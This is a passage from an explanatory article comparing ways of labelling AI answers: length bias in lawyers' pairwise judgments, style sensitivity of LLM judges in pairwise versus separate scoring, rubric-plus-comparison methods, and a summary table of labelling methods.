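In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer meant to be better was also longer. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost every time. The lawyers matched it 66.9% of the time, so they were clearly not choosing by length alone, though length could still have influenced them.

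To test this, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. The excellent answer stayed the same, and Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, Claude aimed for 1,300. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

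Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and everything else, Q:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these equations gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few lawyers, and the researchers' 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

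The calculation assumes that being longer helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter later hurt them, and that nothing else changed. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write 600 more words may add useful analysis. If the additions improved the weaker answers enough to reduce Q by 10 points, L would be 8.3 points and length would account for 41% of the original advantage. If the extra words were padding that made the answers worse, the share would be higher than 66%.

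A preference for longer answers is also not necessarily a bias, since a good legal memo may be long because it covers exceptions and explains its reasoning. The experiment shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on which answer was longer, but it doesn't show whether they valued the length itself or the content it added.

Under the same assumptions, the excellent answers would have won 57.0% of comparisons if the lengths had been equal, which is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only pairs with an excellent answer and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with reversed lengths. Still, much of the comparisons' lead over the rubrics may depend on whether the longer answers deserved to win.

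The most experienced lawyers' choices also give some reason to doubt the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the supposedly better answer 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. Senior lawyers may prefer shorter memos or may have judged less carefully, or the difference could be due to chance, since there were only seven lawyers in the senior group.

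### Does comparing answers make style matter more?

Eight language models given the lawyers' task also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended better answer in 89.0% of comparisons, but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. The intended better answers were nearly always longer, so the model may have been choosing by quality or by length in the comparisons.

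Experiments suggest that comparing answers can make LLM judges more superficial. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had models judge LLMBar's misleading pairs either by comparing the two answers or by scoring each one separately.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared | MT-Bench, scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
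| GPT-3.5 | 36.1% | 52.4% | 60.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 69.4% | 52.3% |

On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 did much worse when it compared answers than when it scored them separately, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, both models matched human votes more often when they compared. Separate scoring may have matched less often there because the scores were whole numbers, which produced many ties. Matching human votes more often also doesn't necessarily mean judging more accurately.

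Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 of the wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but gave the fault too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* measured the effect of style more directly. The researchers took answers that a judge had rejected and made them sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing the facts. The judge reversed its verdict about 35% of the time when it compared the answers in pairs, but only about 9% of the time when it scored them separately. Some verdicts might have changed after even a neutral rewrite.

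Separate scoring did respond to some differences between answers. In another test, one answer followed all its formatting instructions and the other broke some of them. Making the second answer more assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy when they compared the two, but left it about the same when they scored each one separately.

It is unclear whether people behave the same way. Jeong and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people facing complex choices relied on a few easily noticed features. But seeing two answers together can also expose an error. A rater who sees only the friendly pancake recipe has little reason to doubt its 240 ml of milk, but would know that at least one answer was wrong if another said 270 ml.

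The closest human evidence comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters scored two answers and then compared them. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, so comparing and scoring led to similar verdicts. However, the raters had just scored the same answers and may have wanted to be consistent.

Comparing answers directly may also reveal differences that scores miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons are more precise, but some of the agreement could be chance. Raters could not call a tie, and three people guessing would all pick the same answer 25% of the time. When a pair had more than three raters, the researchers kept the three most similar votes, which makes a consistent result more likely.

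JudgmentBench does not answer the question for people either, because it tested pairwise comparisons against rubrics rather than single overall scores, and its better answers were also longer. A direct test would randomly assign people to score or compare the same answers, including some that are wrong but attractive. No published study seems to have done this, so the findings about LLM judges are a reason for caution with human comparisons rather than evidence against them.

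### Combining rubrics with comparisons

Rubrics and comparisons can be combined. Jeong and colleagues had a judge analyze each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, while its agreement with the MT-Bench votes hardly changed.

Several 2026 studies add a rubric to the comparison. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge decides whether each answer meets a criterion and which answer does better on it. This comparison could help when both answers earn the same points, as often happened in JudgmentBench. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that turns a rubric into a fixed series of checks before the judge sees any answers, then uses those checks to score single answers or compare them. With one open model as judge, the system was more accurate than the alternatives on both of the study's comparison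 datasets.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) is more flexible and has the judge follow general principles to write criteria based on the differences between the two answers. The judge can then notice a strength that nobody anticipated, such as the tip about the batter. But it could also turn a conspicuous difference in style into a criterion, which is less likely when the criteria are written before the judge sees the answers.

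*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics a model wrote from the prompt alone could make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Depending on the test, accuracy was 42 to 57% with these rubrics and 64 to 73% with the study's refined ones.

All these experiments used LLM judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that a rubric could also guide human experts before they compare answers. Their lawyers' judgments would be a natural starting point for testing that idea.

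### Labelling methods compared

No study has tested all the main labelling methods on the same answers, so this table's entries on style bias are rough judgments based on separate experiments.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Remaining style bias | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' comparisons | Which answer users prefer overall | Low per vote, but needs thousands of votes | High | Everyday chat, when popularity is the question |
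| Several votes per pair, all published | How preferences vary between people | Several raters for every pair | High in each vote, but divided tastes become visible | Values, tone and other matters of taste |
| Single overall scores | How good one answer seems | One judgment per answer | Lower than in comparisons for LLM judges; unclear for people | Finding answers that are unacceptable |
| Separate ratings | Correctness, clarity and other qualities | Several questions and at least three raters per answer | Moderate; one impression can affect every rating | Finding out why an answer is weak |
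| Expert rubrics | Whether an answer meets listed criteria | Writing the rubric, then about 5 minutes per legal answer | Low for factual criteria, higher for tone and communication | Medicine and other work with known requirements |
| Expert comparisons | Which answer experts prefer overall | About 2 minutes per legal pair, at professional rates | Possibly high for length | Professional writing whose quality is hard to list in advance |
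| Rubric followed by comparison | Overall preference after checking set criteria | Probably more than either method alone | Untested in people | Important work with both fixed requirements and room for judgment |
| Labels made with AI critiques | Preference after an AI points out possible errors | An AI critique plus time to check it | May include the AI's own biases | Code and long answers with hidden errors |
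| Checkable labels | Whether an answer is correct | Low once an answer key or test exists | Almost none, if the key is right | Math, code and factual questions |
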